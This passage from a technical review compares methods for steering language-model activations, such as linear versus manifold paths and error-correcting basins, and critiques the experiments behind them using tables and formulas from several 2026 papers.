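| SpaDE | A landmark point | Concepts of unequal dimension or without flat boundaries | About 62% of variance on Llama; landmarks mix concepts that occur together |
| Local factor model | A region with ten directions | Themes and the variation within them | About 55% of variance on Llama; poor fit on unfamiliar text |
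| Bilinear autoencoder | A quadratic function | A subspace and the shape inside it | Individual functions still vary between versions |

Variance explained is a poor basis for choosing among these methods, because an autoencoder can score well on it and still split a curve across dozens of atoms. A more useful comparison would apply each method to the same Llama layer with the same number of parameters, then measure how many units it needs to reconstruct the weekdays or the temperatures and how much those units also respond to other inputs.

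## Whether interventions should follow the curve

Most steering methods add a fixed vector to a representation, and their success is part of the case that models represent concepts as directions. But a straight path between two points on a loop leaves the loop and crosses a region where the model may never place a representation. The effect on the output depends on how the remaining layers respond to an unfamiliar input. Some experiments suggest that researchers should steer along the curve, while others suggest that later layers correct much of the resulting error.

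### Fitting a curve to the answers

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", along with similar questions about months, letters and ages. They took the representation at the last token of each question after layer 28, just before the model answers, and steered it in three steps:

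1. Reduce the representations to 64 principal axes and average those that share a correct answer. This gives one centroid for Monday, one for Tuesday, and so on.
2. Fit a spline, a smooth chain of cubic polynomials, that passes through every centroid in order.
3. Take 50 points along the curve between two answers, put each into the model in place of the original representation, and record the output.

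For letters and ages, the researchers supplied the order. For weekdays and months, they used each centroid's angle in the plane of the first two principal axes.

If c₀ and c₁ are two centroids and t runs from 0 to 1, the two kinds of path are

- straight line: (1 − t) c₀ + t c₁
- manifold steering: s((1 − t) u₀ + t u₁)

Here u₀ and u₁ are positions along the curve, and the function s turns a position into a representation.

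Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the outputs. For each answer they averaged the model's probabilities for the seven days, with one extra entry for all other tokens. They measured the distance between two outputs p and q as

d = |√p − √q| / √2

The distance between outputs here is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs with nothing in common. The model gives most of the probability to one day and much of the rest to the days next to it, so the outputs for the seven days also form a loop.

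The table shows how well distances between representations match distances along the output curve.

| Task | Correlation, measured along the curve | Correlation, measured in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the two curves have nearly the same shape, up to a change of scale.

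However, a model without any curve could produce the same pattern. Suppose it gave each of the 91 ages a direction perpendicular to all the others and always answered with confidence. Paths through the centroids and through the outputs, taken in order of age, would each have steps of equal length, so distances along the two paths would correlate almost perfectly. The straight-line distance would be the same for every pair of ages, so it would carry no information about their order.

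On a flat circle, straight-line distances would correlate with distances along the circle at about 0.98. The correlations for weekdays and months are lower, which suggests that these loops wind through more than two dimensions, or that each day and month also has a direction of its own.

### What happens between Monday and Thursday

When the researchers steered along the curve, the most likely answer moved through the days in order. On the straight path, probability jumped between non-neighbouring days, which they call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens together had more probability than any single answer.

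To measure how unnatural the outputs were, they compared each output p with the closest point q on the output curve, using

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

and added up the results for the 50 points on the path. Lower totals are better.

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Straight paths score almost three times as high on average, but the absolute differences for weekdays are small. A total of 0.93 is 0.019 per point, or a 98% overlap between the steered output and a natural one. For ages, the overlap is about 76% on straight paths and 90% along the curve. A low total doesn't show that a path passed through the days in between, because a path that jumps can also have a low total if most of its points produce a natural output for one end or the other.

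The jumps are hard to explain with a flat circle. Suppose later layers take the dot product of the activation with each of seven day vectors and pick the largest. On a flat circle, a straight path from Monday to Thursday still passes through the angles of Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model would become less confident but would name the days in order. Seven perpendicular directions would produce a jump, because Monday would have the largest dot product until the midpoint and Thursday after it.

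The orderly changes along the curve are also partly guaranteed, because the spline passes exactly through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday. A chain of straight lines between neighbouring centroids would pass through the same points, so comparing it with the spline would show whether the bend between centroids matters. Fitting a spline through the days in shuffled order would test the effect of their natural order.

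The two methods also changed different amounts of the representation. Straight-line steering replaced all 4,096 numbers, while manifold steering replaced the 64 principal coordinates and kept the rest from the original prompt. The unchanged part may have helped keep the outputs natural.

The straight and curved paths both end at the centroid for the same answer. A researcher who only wants the model to output "Thursday" can use the straight path, so the choice of path matters mainly for intermediate values.

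### Working back from the outputs

In the reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues started with a path along the output curve and searched for representations that would produce it. The search began with a straight line and adjusted ten control points until the outputs at 20 positions were close to their targets. The table shows how closely the resulting paths followed the original curve of representations. An R² of 1 means every point on the path lies on that curve.

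| Task | Path found by the search | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

This is better evidence than the forward test because the search had no direct access to the fitted curve. It shows that the outputs depend on many of the same directions in which the curve bends. But the search covered only the 32 leading principal axes, and for three of the tasks it penalised representations of unusual length. The R² also doesn't measure departures in directions that the original curve doesn't use.

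These restrictions matter because the weekday outputs have only seven independent numbers, so many representations in the 32-dimensional search space give the same output. The test also can't distinguish a curve from a list of centroids, since a path that has to produce Tuesday and then Wednesday would probably pass near their centroids either way.

Intervening at layer 28 is another limitation, because only about three layers remain after it and the representation already contains the answer. A close match between representations and outputs is much less surprising there than in the middle of the network. The researchers chose a late layer to make sure the model had finished forming the curve, which fits Feucht and colleagues' finding that the calendar circle reaches the last token late. The experiment therefore concerns how the model turns a finished answer into words. Steering the quantities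 the model uses to reach that answer remains future work.

### A grid of words and a car on a hill

A task with invented structure gives better evidence that manifold steering isn't limited to familiar sequences. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words such as "film" and "rain" to the points of a 5-by-5 grid. They prompted the model with a random walk of 2,048 words on this grid, from which it learned to predict which words could come next.

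The researchers fitted one surface to the representations and another to the outputs. Distances along the two surfaces correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances between representations. Steering along one coordinate of the surface moved the predicted position horizontally with little vertical change, and steering along the other did the reverse. Straight-line steering again made the position jump. Only the prompt determines which words are neighbours in this task, so their arrangement can't come from the statistics of the training text. But the researchers used the known grid coordinates to fit the surface.

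They also trained a small video model on Mountain Car, a game in which a car must build momentum to leave a valley. An encoder turns each frame into 64 numbers, and the rest of the network predicts the next frame. The representations form a curve that follows the car's position and nearly closes, because frames at the left wall and at the goal have similar representations.

Distances along this curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances between "outputs", compared with 0.06 for distances along straight lines. However, these outputs are probabilities for each position, not the model's frames. The researchers calculated them from how close a representation was to points on the fitted curve, so they compared the representations with a function of themselves. Their reverse test on this model has the same problem, because matching those probabilities forces the search back towards the curve.

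The frames are better evidence. In the example shown, steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along the straight path produced a blurred or ambiguous car that then jumped to its destination.

### Learning the path without labels

Manifold steering needs a label for every example and an order for the labels. Both are easy to supply for weekdays but not for most concepts. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) removes both requirements by learning from the model's outputs which changes to the activations matter.

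They train an encoder, a small network that turns a representation into a short list of numbers, so that distances between these lists match the Hellinger distances between the model's outputs. They then look for the path that minimises

Σ √( |JΔ|² + ε|Δ|² )

where Δ is a small step, the matrix J measures how much the encoder's output changes with the representation, and ε is a small constant. Steps that would change the model's output count as long, and steps that wouldn't count as short. If every direction counted equally, the shortest path would be a straight line.

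On the same four tasks, the method's paths ended with 1.4 to 5.7 times as much probability on the target answer as those of the better baseline (straight-line steering or the spline). The method scored 12 times better on the measure of unnatural outputs for weekdays and 2.4 times better for months, but worse for letters and ages. It therefore works without labelled training examples, but it doesn't reliably produce more natural paths when there are many possible answers.

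It also needs some supervision. The researchers have to list the tokens that count as answers, and they used labelled centroids as the endpoints when they evaluated the paths. The 1,029 weekday prompts contain only 49 different facts, each in 21 wordings.

Oozeer and colleagues' comparison is unequal in the opposite way from Wurgaft's. They replaced the entire representation in their own method but only 64 coordinates in the baselines, and they acknowledge that this explains part of the gain in target probability. A version of the encoder that learned only from distances between representations, within the 64 coordinates, had no useful effect. So the benefit may come from learning what changes the output, or from replacing more of the representation, rather than from the shape the representations form. Oozeer and colleagues claim only that a smooth manifold is a useful approximation.

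### Steering a whole distribution

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. Because the output is a full distribution, a researcher can check whether steering changes more than it should.

The representations formed one curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and another as the standard deviation varied with the mean fixed. The researchers then steered last-layer representations from a mean of 300 towards 700. Halfway, the output should have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. Steering in a straight line made the output distribution much wider, while steering along the curve roughly preserved its width.

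This isn't an inevitable result of moving in a straight line. Apart from a rescaling step, the last layer's representation determines the scores of the next numbers through one matrix multiplication, so averaging two representations roughly averages their scores. For a perfect normal distribution with mean μ, the score of the number x is

−(x − μ)² / (2 · 100²)

plus a constant. Averaging the scores for μ = 300 and μ = 700 gives exactly the scores for μ = 500, with the same width. The wider output therefore suggests that the model's scores depart from this formula, perhaps for numbers far from the mean, or that the rescaling step matters.

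In a second method, the researchers trained a linear probe for each of several means and used the probes to choose a direction that changes along the path. This preserved the width only for means between 300 and 500. They also found that the curve for the mean and the curve for the standard deviation can't simply be added together, so a path fitted at a standard deviation of 100 may be wrong at 50.

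In another of their experiments, the numbers in the prompt switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions became wider and took about 300 tokens to narrow again, so the model's own route between the two means left the curve of constant width. Which path is better depends on whether the researcher wants to change only the mean or to imitate how the model responds to new evidence.

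Sarfati and colleagues studied only numerical prompts, and in their main comparison they steered the last layer, so no later layer could correct an unusual representation.

### Regions that pull representations back

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, looked for such corrections in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They started with a natural representation x and traced a circle of the same length around the origin:

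γ(θ) = |x| (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here x̂ is the direction of x, u is a perpendicular direction, and θ = 0 gives x itself. They passed each point on the circle through one or more layers and measured how fast the output moved as θ changed. Where the speed is low, the layers bring neighbouring points closer together than they do elsewhere on the circle.

Natural representations were in low-speed regions, and speed peaked about 90° away on either side. When a circle passed through two natural representations, each usually had its own low-speed region, with a higher-speed region between them. Finlayson and colleagues call the low-speed regions attracting basins.

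To test whether the basins are specific to natural representations, they made three kinds of synthetic representations. The first had random directions and natural lengths, and was easy to tell from natural representations. They sampled the second from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the natural representations, and made the third by shuffling each coordinate separately among natural representations. They then tried to tell the Gaussian and shuffled vectors from natural ones by how much a layer lengthened each vector and by the height of the barrier between pairs. In the table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

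| Test | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthening, Gaussian (best layer) | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.965 |
| Lengthening, shuffled (best layer) | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| Barrier, Gaussian | 0.963 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
| Barrier, shuffled | 0.980 | 0.996 | 0.986 |

Many layers initially shortened the Gaussian and shuffled representations, but usually lengthened natural ones slightly. After several layers, the Gaussian and shuffled representations grew at nearly the same rate as natural ones, which suggests that the model had moved them into more natural regions.

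This is good evidence that layers respond differently to natural representations, but "attracting" is a stronger claim. A low speed compared with the rest of the circle doesn't by itself show that two points get closer, because they could still be moving apart more slowly. The basins also don't count against the view that concepts are directions, since a sparse sum of directions is not a Gaussian cloud either. They are not strata either, because a barrier marks a change in how later layers respond, not in local dimension.

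If layers do correct errors, the corrections should compound. If each layer removed 30% of a displacement, about a third would remain after three layers (0.7³ = 0.34), but only 0.3% after 16. Straight-line steering in the middle of a network could then work well even if it moved activations off the curve, as long as they ended up in the right basin.

### Choosing how far to push

Finlayson and colleagues used the basins to choose the strength of a steering vector that makes Llama switch from English to Chinese. The vector is the difference between the average layer-16 representations of Wikipedia texts in the two languages. Along this direction, English and Chinese representations have separate basins, and moving from one to the other usually changes the script of the next token.

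A fixed strength can stop short of the Chinese basin for one token and overshoot it for another. Their adaptive method uses the same vector but chooses a strength for each token that moves its representation to the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring basin. They compared this with a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 English tokens and with the best possible strength for each token. The table gives the share of next tokens in each script for 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia and 10,000 of other web text. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, don't belong to any particular language.

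| Strength | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: non-Chinese | Web text: Chinese | Web text: non-Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Tuned, same for all tokens | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each token | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

On web text, the adaptive method produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese tokens, in relative terms, than the tuned fixed strength. It achieved about 40% of the possible improvement in Chinese tokens there, but only 9% on Wikipedia, where the researchers had tuned the fixed strength. The basins therefore help most when the text differs from the tuning data.

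The test doesn't measure whether the Chinese text makes sense. A simpler rule, such as scaling the vector to the length of each representation, might achieve part of the same gain. The original vector, which followed no curve, also usually worked.

### Where the two accounts differ

The manifold-steering and attracting-basin papers share ten authors, including Wurgaft, so their positions do not come from rival groups. Both accounts imply that natural representations occupy a limited part of the space and that steering too far can damage the output, but they make different predictions about how the damage occurs.

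| Intervention | If the output depends on staying on the curve | If later layers pull representations back |
|---|---|---|
| A small step off the curve | The output gets steadily worse | Little changes until the step crosses a barrier |
| Halfway along a straight path | A blend or an unrelated answer | Usually one natural answer, with an abrupt switch |
| The same step in an earlier layer | About as much damage | Less damage, because more layers can correct it |
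| A move to a distant value | Best through the values in between | A straight step of the right length is enough |

The weekday experiment partly fits both columns, because answers switched abruptly and unrelated tokens sometimes became likely near the middle. Sarfati's widened distributions fit the first column, but they come from the last layer, where the second account predicts no correction.

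General studies of steering strength don't settle the question either. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured two effects of increasing an intervention's strength in a Gemma and a Qwen model. The first was the model's preference for a target concept, such as a positive restaurant review over a negative one. The second was how likely the model was to give a suitable answer of either kind. Preference rose roughly in proportion to strength at first and then levelled off. Suitable answers were most likely near zero strength and became less likely as strength grew.

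Xu and colleagues explain the decline by assuming that strong interventions push representations off a manifold. They fit formulas to the measured decline but don't locate the manifold. Leaving a basin would explain the decline equally well. The steady early rise in preference is harder to explain if the barriers are sharp, unless averaging over many prompts smooths out the jumps. Small changes to the model's weights gave similar curves, so the decline isn't specific to adding a fixed vector.

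The two accounts may also apply at different scales. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that very similar representations, such as those of one token in slightly different contexts, may lie on a low-dimensional manifold. English and Chinese could then have separate basins, while a curve for temperature or age could run within one basin or pass through several. A straight step would then change the language, but setting a precise temperature could require following the curve.

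By the measure of lengthening, the separation between natural and Gaussian representations in Llama 3.1 8B is 0.963 at layer 16, where the language steering took place, but only 0.759 at layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues compared their paths. Researchers could test whether later layers correct departures from the surface by repeating the comparison of straight and curved paths at several layers, replacing the same coordinates in both methods. If later layers do correct them, the advantage of following the surface should shrink as the number of remaining layers grows. The calendar questions are unsuitable for this test because their loop reaches the last token so late, but the grid of words would work if its surface forms earlier.
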